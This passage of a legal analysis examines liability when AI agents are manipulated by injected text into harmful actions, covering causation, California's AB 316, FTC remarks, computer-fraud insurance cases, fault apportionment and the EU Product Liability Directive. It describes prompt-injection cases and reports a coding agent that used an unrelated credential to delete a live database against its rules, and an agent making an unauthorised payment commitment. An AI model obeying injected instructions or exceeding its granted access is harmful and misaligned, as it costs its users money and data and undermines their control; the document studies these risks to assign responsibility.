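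A sensible way to choose the description is to look at the precaution the defendant left out. Bankr's old rule to ignore Grok's replies would have stopped a request in Morse code as easily as one in plain English, so the Morse code is irrelevant to whether Bankr was careless. Likewise, a check against the supplier register doesn't depend on how the attacker words the message. A novel attack helps the deployer only if it would have defeated every precaution a reasonable deployer would have taken.

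### Whether the agent's own processing can break the chain

The firm might blame the email-reading agent instead of the attacker, pointing out that the agent had the genuine invoice but unexpectedly chose the other number. The Texas Law Review note reports a suggestion that a learning system's behaviour could be so unpredictable that it counts as a superseding cause. The note concludes that courts are unlikely to accept this, because they no longer require a defendant to foresee exactly how a harm comes about.

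Hart and Honoré's principle doesn't help the firm either, because it concerns the free, deliberate and informed acts of people. The agent was also doing the job the firm had given it. Criminal law distinguishes *responsive* intervening causes from *coincidental* ones. *§ 14.03 Proximate Cause (or "Legal Cause")* describes a responsive cause as a reaction to what the defendant did. Such a cause normally breaks the chain only if it is highly abnormal. An agent's answer to a message in a mailbox it was set up to read is responsive, and agents follow false text often enough that the response is ordinary.

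Randomness doesn't change this. If the agent would have ignored the message nine times out of ten, the firm can argue that it wasn't careless because harm was unlikely. But that doesn't make the agent's tenth answer a new and independent act.

Abungu also argues that developers should not escape liability by pointing to a system's unpredictability, because it results from their choice of designs that favour performance over being easy to interpret. A developer could fairly object that no equally capable and fully predictable language model exists, so the choice was whether to build the system at all. A deployer has more options, because it can use ordinary code to limit which accounts the agent may pay, even though it can't make the model predictable.

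*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident that shows the argument without an attacker. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a problem with a credential. It found another access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database, all in about nine seconds. The agent broke written safety rules that PocketOS had given it. If a customer sued, PocketOS might say that it had forbidden the deletion. The customer could reply that the token allowed the deletion and that no human had to confirm it.

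Companies have already tried to present software as a separate actor. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

### California's AB 316

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from asserting as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

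The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) justifies the bill on the grounds that autonomous systems can behave in ways their developers and deployers don't foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply rules based on foreseeability and blame. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reports no known case of a defendant successfully using the defence that an AI acted autonomously, and cites Air Canada as a defendant that tried.

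Business groups feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. According to a floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025), amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified the bill's effect on defences and evidence. The final text leaves a defendant free to present:

- any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability;
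- evidence about the comparative fault of any other person or entity.

The plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

AB 316 therefore has little effect on the software firm's main defence, which is that an attacker caused the loss. The attacker is another person, whose fault the firm may prove. The statute matters more when there is no attacker. If the email-reading agent had miscopied the account number, the firm could not defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own.

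The forbidden defence is hard to distinguish from the permitted ones. A defendant may not argue that the AI acted autonomously, but may apparently argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. If a court accepted the second argument whenever a model behaved oddly, the prohibition would have very little effect. It would make more sense to let the defendant argue that the kind of harm was unforeseeable, but to give no weight to the mere fact that the model's choice was surprising.

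An attacker who makes another company's agent send money has arguably "used" that agent, so the attacker may also be barred from arguing in defense that the agent acted autonomously.

### The FTC chairman's remarks

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took a similar position at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. He objected to the idea that agents break loose and have wills of their own. Zweifel-Keegan quotes him as saying that if "someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," nobody would ask what to do about the tool. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) reports his conclusion that "the man who wielded the hammer" should suffer the consequences.

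Ferguson was talking about companies that said their agents had escaped their control. He said audit trails later showed that the agents had done what they were told. His comparison is harder to apply to an induced action, because the person instructing the tool is often a stranger. Taken literally, his hammer remark puts responsibility on the attacker, but it leaves open whether the company that left its agent within the attacker's reach should pay as well.

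Ferguson's earlier views suggest he would require more than the possibility of misuse before holding a provider responsible. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Brinsa explains that Ferguson would hold the provider of a product with lawful uses responsible only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient would use it to break the law. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025.

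The remarks have no legal force. Brinsa notes that no rule, statute or court decision backs them, and that a real case would still depend on its facts and on causation. But they indicate how the FTC may treat a company that describes its agent as "rogue". Zweifel-Keegan reports that the agency has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR. The investigation reportedly covers incidents where agents operated outside their test environments.

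No court appears to have published a ruling yet on who is liable when an attacker hijacks an AI agent. In August, Stan (2026) wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that nobody was sure who would be liable even for agents that had broken into other companies without an attacker's help.

### Insurance for losses caused "directly" by computer fraud

Courts have decided a closely related question about human employees. Many businesses have insurance against computer fraud, which often covers only losses that result "directly" from it. When a fraudster's email leads an employee to send money to the wrong account, the insurer can argue that the employee's decision came between the fraud and the loss. US federal appeals courts have disagreed about this:

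| Case | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Apache* (Fifth Circuit, 2016) | A false supplier sent new bank details; the net loss was about $2.4 million | Not covered |
| *Medidata* (Second Circuit, 2018) | Emails seemed to come from the company's president; employees sent about $4.8 million | Covered |
| *American Tooling Center* (Sixth Circuit, 2018) | A false supplier sent new bank details; the company paid about $834,000 | Covered |
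| *Principle Solutions* (Eleventh Circuit, 2019) | A false executive and a false lawyer obtained about $1.7 million | Covered |
| *Mississippi Silicon* (Fifth Circuit, 2021) | A false supplier sent new bank details; the company paid about $1 million | Not covered as computer fraud |
| *Ernst & Haas* (Ninth Circuit, 2022) | Emails posing as a manager led a clerk to pay $200,000 | Claim allowed to proceed |

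The facts of *Apache* are almost those of the invoice case, with people in place of software. A caller claiming to represent a supplier asked Apache to change the supplier's bank details. Apache asked for the request on the supplier's letterhead, and the fraudsters emailed one. An employee checked it by calling the number on the letter, which the fraudsters had supplied. The court held that the email was "merely incidental" to a transfer that Apache had authorized.

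In *Medidata*, the court treated a direct loss as one that the fraud had proximately caused. Employees had to act before any money moved, but the court did not think their actions broke the causal connection, because the false emails had prompted them. The court in *Principle Solutions* reasoned similarly, even though the company's bank had also paused to ask about the transfer.

The court in *American Tooling Center* reached the same result using a stricter meaning of "direct". It assumed that the word required an immediate loss, and held that the company lost its money immediately when it paid the impostor. The fraud had also induced the employees' steps before the payment. This reasoning fits an AI agent's induced action well, since the agent's steps between reading a message and making a payment are also a response to the message.

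The courts in these decisions applied the laws of different states to policies with different wording, so the decisions don't form a single rule. In *Mississippi Silicon*, for example, the policy covered only transfers made without the company's knowledge or consent, and employees knew about the payments. The company received $100,000 under a separate clause for *social engineering*, the insurance industry's term for tricking people into sending money.

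If an agent makes the payment with no employee involved, a company has a better argument that the computer fraud directly caused the loss. The company can even answer the reasoning in *Apache* more easily, because nobody made telephone calls or approved a change of account. But the insurer could argue, as the bank would, that the agent's transfer was authorized.

An insurance policy's wording can also affect coverage in unexpected ways when software replaces a clerk. The policy in *American Tooling Center* excluded some losses from data entered by "a natural person" with authority to use the company's system. An AI agent isn't a natural person, so that exclusion wouldn't apply to data the agent entered. But a social engineering clause that covers only transfers by a deceived employee won't cover an agent's payment if no employee read the false notice.

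## How liability is divided among the contributors

If neither the bank nor an insurer covers the $40,000, the company can try to recover it from others who contributed to the loss. Suppose one software firm deployed the purchasing agent, another firm operates the email-reading agent, and a third company developed the language model behind both. Seven parties could then bear some of the loss:

| Contributor | Duty it may have breached | Cheapest precaution |
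|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Not to deceive or steal | Not sending the message |
| Email service | Whatever its contract promises about filtering, and probably nothing more | Marking a message whose sender's address differs from the supplier's usual one |
| Operator of the email-reading agent | To take reasonable care over facts it supplies to a business customer | Reporting where the number came from and that the invoice gives a different one |
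| Model developer | Probably none under current US law, because the loss is purely financial | Testing the model on false notices and telling customers the results |
| Deployer of the purchasing agent | To set up payments with reasonable skill, as its contract probably requires | Comparing the number with the supplier register in ordinary code |
| Company, as user | To take reasonable care of its own money | Telling its bank to pay only registered accounts |
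| Bank | To follow the agreed security procedure and the company's instructions | Asking the company to confirm its first payment to a new account |

The deployer's check probably gives the most protection for the effort, but a party doesn't have a duty to take a precaution just because it is easy. Even if the email service could easily mark suspicious messages, it might not be liable to the company for failing to do so.

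### What an upstream operator owes

The operator of the email-reading agent might say that its software only summarized the mailbox. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, sets out what a claimant must prove in US law for *negligent misrepresentation*:

- the defendant supplied false information in the course of business for someone else's guidance;
- the defendant did not take reasonable care;
- the claimant justifiably relied on the information;
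- the claimant lost money as a result.

The company has a good claim on these terms. It paid for the service, and its purchasing agent asked for the number to make a payment. A summary also involves choosing what to leave out, and the email-reading agent returned one of the two account numbers it had without mentioning the other. If it had answered that a recent email gave a new number that didn't match the invoice, the answer would have been true and the company could hardly have called it a misrepresentation.

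Yao would hold developers responsible for hiding *epistemic metadata*, such as sources and confidence levels, from people who rely on a system's advice, but would hold a professional responsible for ignoring a clear warning. When another agent receives the advice, a warning helps only if the deployer has configured that agent to act on it. A deployer whose agent discards the warning should therefore take on much of the responsibility that a professional would bear for ignoring it.

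A translator owes less, at least to strangers. Grok translated the Morse code accurately, and nothing suggests that xAI offered the translation to Bankr as guidance on payments. As a stranger to xAI, Bankr would also face the usual obstacle to recovering a purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan illustrates this in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* with *Ultramares v Touche*, a 1931 New York case. A lender lost money relying on an audit that accountants had carelessly prepared for a client, but could not recover because it had no contract or other special relationship with the accountants. Ramakrishnan adds the example of a famous stock trader whose talking parrot escapes. The trader would owe nothing to a stranger who bought shares on the parrot's advice, even if the loss was foreseeable.

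Bankr could reply that xAI had reason to know, after the token launches of March 2025, that Bankrbot might act on Grok's words. That makes the loss more foreseeable, but foreseeability was not enough to establish liability in *Ultramares*. Bankr could also have ignored Grok's replies with almost no effort, while xAI would have had to check every translation for possible payment orders. The answer might change if xAI had invited other companies to treat Grok's replies as instructions from its account holder.

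### Dividing the $40,000

Suppose the attacker has vanished, and a court finds both the deployer and the email agent's operator negligent but finds no liability on the part of the email service, the developer or the bank. Three rules then determine who pays:

- Under *comparative fault*, the court gives each party at fault a percentage, and a claimant who was partly at fault recovers less.
- Under *joint and several liability*, the claimant can collect the whole recoverable amount from any one defendant. Under *several liability*, each defendant pays only its own percentage.
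- Under *contribution*, a defendant that has paid more than its share can recover the excess from the others.

Suppose the jury puts 60% of the fault on the attacker, 20% on the deployer, 10% on the operator and 10% on the company, which never told its bank to restrict payments. The attacker's share is $24,000, and US states differ on who should bear a share that nobody can collect:

| Treatment of the attacker's share | Company bears | Deployer bears | Operator bears |
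|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability: it stays with the company | $28,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Joint and several liability: it falls on the two firms | $4,000 | $24,000 | $12,000 |
| Reallocation: everyone else bears it in proportion to fault | $10,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |

Under joint and several liability, the company could collect $36,000 from the deployer, which could then claim $12,000 from the operator. If the operator had gone bankrupt, the deployer would bear the full $36,000 with only 20% of the fault. That seems harsh, but under several liability the company would instead bear $32,000 with 10% of the fault.

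The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* supports the company here. Under it, a defendant who is liable for failing to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong should also be liable for the wrongdoer's share. If the deployer could subtract the thief's share, which will nearly always be the largest, its duty to guard against thieves would have little effect.

The company's own fault can matter more than these figures suggest. In a few US states, any fault by the company would defeat its negligence claim, and many others reject a claim if the claimant bears more than half the fault. The contracts may matter even more. If the deployer's terms limit its liability to the fees it received, the company may recover only those fees, whatever share of the fault a jury would have assigned to the deployer.

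### Why a causal share is not a share of fault

An investigator could calculate Shapley values from replays of the run, but they would be a poor basis for dividing liability because they measure causal contribution, not fault. Suppose the theft could not have happened without all four of these factors: the supplier's genuine invoice, the attacker's message, the email-reading agent's answer and the missing register check. Each would have a Shapley value of 1/4, so the innocent supplier would owe $10,000, as much as the attacker.

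The shares also depend on which causes the investigator lists. If the invoice is left out, the other three causes each have a one-third share, or about $13,333. If the operator had then divided its work between two agents, both necessary, its total share would rise from one third to one half, even though it had done nothing worse.

Limiting the list to wrongful acts removes the supplier, but the attacker, the operator and the deployer would still score 1/3 each, even though the attacker meant to steal and the others were only careless. A court deciding fault compares what each party did with what it should have done, and considers how serious the failure was and whether it was deliberate. Causal measures are more useful for separating losses. If one firm's error misdirected $30,000 and another's misdirected $10,000, a replay could show which firm should be liable for which sum.

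### The EU's Product Liability Directive

A claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness if the law makes a manufacturer liable for defects. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), imposes this liability for products that reach the EU market or enter service there after 8 December 2026, a date set by a correction in May 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 rules.

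Article 4 of the directive counts software as a product. The recitals in the Council of the EU's text include software used over the internet and treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Information is not a product, so although an email-reading agent can be defective, a false web page or supplier record that misleads it can't. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

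Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the law requires or that people may reasonably expect. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but Articles 9 and 10 help with evidence that the manufacturer holds:

| What the claimant shows | What follows |
|---|---|
| The claim is plausible | The court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate |
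| The manufacturer did not disclose that evidence | The court presumes a defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | The court presumes a defect |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The court presumes causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, but a defect or causal link is likely | The court presumes the defect, the causal link or both |

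The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It therefore has a reason to keep logs that could show how its agent really behaved.

Suppose a consumer's agent reads a web page with hidden instructions from a stranger and deletes the family's photos. Under Article 13, a third party's part in causing the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, but the consumer's own fault can. Where several manufacturers are liable, Article 12 lets the consumer claim the full amount from any of them. These manufacturers could include the developer of a defective model built into the agent, unless the developer proves that the defect came from the agent's design or from instructions the agent's manufacturer gave the developer.

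The main dispute would be whether an agent that obeys hidden text is defective. Under the recitals, a security vulnerability can be a defect, and a manufacturer can't make an unsafe product safe by adding warnings. The manufacturer could argue that nobody can prevent every injection, so the public may not expect complete protection. That argument is reasonable for a clever new attack but weaker for an agent that can permanently delete files without asking. Under Article 11, manufacturers are also not liable for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defense is unlikely to help, because prompt injection is well known even though it has no complete fix.

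The directive covers only some of the losses that induced actions cause:

| Loss | Covered if a defect caused it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An injury after hidden text makes an agent overheat a home | Yes | It is a personal injury |
| A consumer's deleted photos | Yes, unless the consumer can restore them for free | The data had no professional use |
| A business's deleted customer database | No | The data had a professional use |
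| $400 sent from a consumer's bank account to a thief | Probably not | The loss is purely financial |
| The company's $40,000 | No | The claimant is a company, and the loss is purely financial |

Article 6 requires damage to or destruction of property, and a thief who receives money has caused neither. The company would have to rely on its contracts and ordinary national law, which the directive leaves in place.

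### Judging the agent or the people behind it

Several scholars have proposed ways to adapt the law to agents. Yao would have courts use an agent's log to classify the step that caused the harm:

- *Pure tool use*, where a person controls each step, stays under the usual rules on defective products and warnings.
- In *collaborative planning*, a person sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, or the agent advises and the person acts. Yao compares these with hiring a contractor and relying on a consultant.
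- In *autonomous drift*, the agent pursues a new goal that nobody gave it. The user would not be liable, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. He ultimately paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao treats the sponsorship as an unauthorized means to an authorized goal. The developer or deployer may be liable for letting the agent make such a commitment without a spending limit or confirmation, while a user who knowingly gave it general payment authority would share the fault.

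Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard would require developers to build in four safeguards: confirmation before high-risk actions, information about sources and uncertainty, regular checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, and tamper-evident logs. A court could check for these features without judging whether a model's output was reasonable. If logs were missing, the court could draw conclusions against whoever controlled the logging.

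The classification works for the invoice, because looking up an account number was an ordinary means of making the payment the company wanted. It fits less well when a hidden instruction makes an email-summarizing agent send $400 to a thief. The logs would show a goal the user never gave, which Yao would class as drift, but the goal came from an attacker rather than from the agent. Confirmation may also fail, because users may get used to approving requests, as Yao acknowledges, and a manager who sees an unfamiliar account number with no warning has little reason to reject it.

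In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) suggest examining the agent itself for evidence about the people responsible for it. They treat its pursuit of goals as a stand-in for intent, its predictions as a stand-in for foresight, and its safety design as a stand-in for the standard of care. A causal graph connects the agents with their developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users so that a court can trace and divide responsibility. Their case studies range from a self-driving car crash to algorithmic price-fixing.

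A graph like this would help a court understand a long chain of agents, especially if one agent had created others. But only part of the evidence would be useful in the invoice case. The purchasing agent's lack of a register check would help the court determine fault much more than its goal of paying the supplier would, and the court could assess that omission directly as the deployer's decision.

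Ramakrishnan makes a related objection to *vicarious liability*, which would make developers or users liable for an agent's "torts" as employers are for their employees'. Suppose a model calls a poisonous mushroom edible because its developer connected it to an unreliable database. The model may have behaved sensibly given the information it had, but Ramakrishnan argues that the developer should presumptively be liable if it was careless in supplying that information. The purchasing agent was in the same position when it received a false number and used it correctly. If liability depended on the agent's carelessness, its deployer might escape liability because it had given the agent nothing to check the number against.

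### Who owes a duty over lost money

Ramakrishnan would base developers' liability on negligence. It applies to almost any risky conduct, including internal use of a model or carelessness that lets someone steal it, whereas product liability covers only what a company sells or distributes. But negligence leaves what Ramakrishnan calls a *remedial black hole*. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a consumer, the consumer may have no negligence claim, because the developer owed no duty to prevent a purely financial loss.

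Ramakrishnan would require developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them, such as fraud. Ramakrishnan would also let a claimant take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model clearly malfunctioned. A recent New York case, *Moore Charitable Foundation v PJT Partners*, offers some support. The state's highest court allowed a claim that an investment bank had negligently supervised an employee who defrauded an outsider, although the loss was purely financial.

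The new duty would not help the company recover its $40,000 from the model developer. Neither agent defrauded anyone, and a human clerk in the purchasing agent's place would have been the fraudster's victim. Believing a plausible notice may not be a clear malfunction, either. Ramakrishnan also considers a duty based on people's clear safety expectations, which would fit the email-summarizing agent better, because someone who asks for a summary of their email surely expects that the agent won't send $400 to a stranger after reading it.

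Ramakrishnan acknowledges that even an improved law of negligence could discourage safety research. A developer that tests its model on false notices and publishes a high failure rate gives future claimants evidence that the harm was foreseeable. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' work before any harm occurs.

### Whether ordinary tort law is enough

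In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that courts need only refine existing law. Developers and deployers would share liability to people who had no choice about an agent's use, and a deployer's responsibility would rise with its knowledge of the agent's limits. This could partly address Ramakrishnan's concern about safety research, because a developer that disclosed a high failure rate would shift some responsibility to deployers who used the model anyway. The company also chose to use an agent, so under Herbosch's approach courts would expect more care from it than from a patient whose doctor used AI without their knowledge.

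Causation is harder to prove, because even a careful developer's model makes mistakes. Herbosch points to medical cases, where some courts compensate a patient for the *loss of a chance* of recovery. Suppose a reasonably trained model stops 40% of thefts like this one in replays. The usual test requires the company to show that better training would more likely than not have saved its money, so it would get nothing from the developer. Under a loss-of-chance rule, it could recover 40% of the loss, or $16,000. If the figure were 60%, the company would get the full $40,000 under the usual test and $24,000 under the loss-of-chance rule.

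Courts have mostly limited this rule to medical negligence. Herbosch suggests extending it to other harms from AI, or making defendants disprove causation, and would treat good logging as part of reasonable care. These changes would help claimants who struggle with proof, but not those to whom the developer owed no duty. In a case of stolen money, Ramakrishnan's question of whether the developer owed a duty therefore has to come first.

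### Insurance and no-fault funds

Insurance and compensation funds can pay victims without a long argument about fault. They are most useful when the attacker has vanished and a liable firm is bankrupt. Yao reports that insurers have begun selling cover specifically for AI, including a policy for small businesses that Munich Re's HSB announced in March 2026.

The usual objection is *moral hazard*, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. If a fund charges every deployer the same premium, a deployer that skips a $5 check on new bank details saves $5 and may add an expected $40 to their shared costs. Yao therefore suggests charging lower premiums for systems with the Reasonable Agent safeguards and using logs to set premiums.

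Herbosch argues that society has reason to bear part of the cost. An AI system can benefit people who don't pay for it, as when a safer car protects cyclists, and companies facing full liability might build too few such systems. Herbosch suggests compulsory insurance or public subsidies to cover some of the harm. This argument is stronger for medicine and transport than for an agent that pays invoices, because most of that agent's benefits go to the company that uses it.

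The Product Liability Directive lets EU countries compensate victims through existing or new schemes when nobody is liable or the liable firms are insolvent, preferably without public money. But this provision covers only the kinds of damage in the directive, so it wouldn't help the company. A fund for misdirected payments would need its own rules, perhaps modelled on the UK's equal split between sending and receiving firms. Even if it compensated victims regardless of fault, it would need reliable logs to distinguish payments caused by false text from those the customer regretted.
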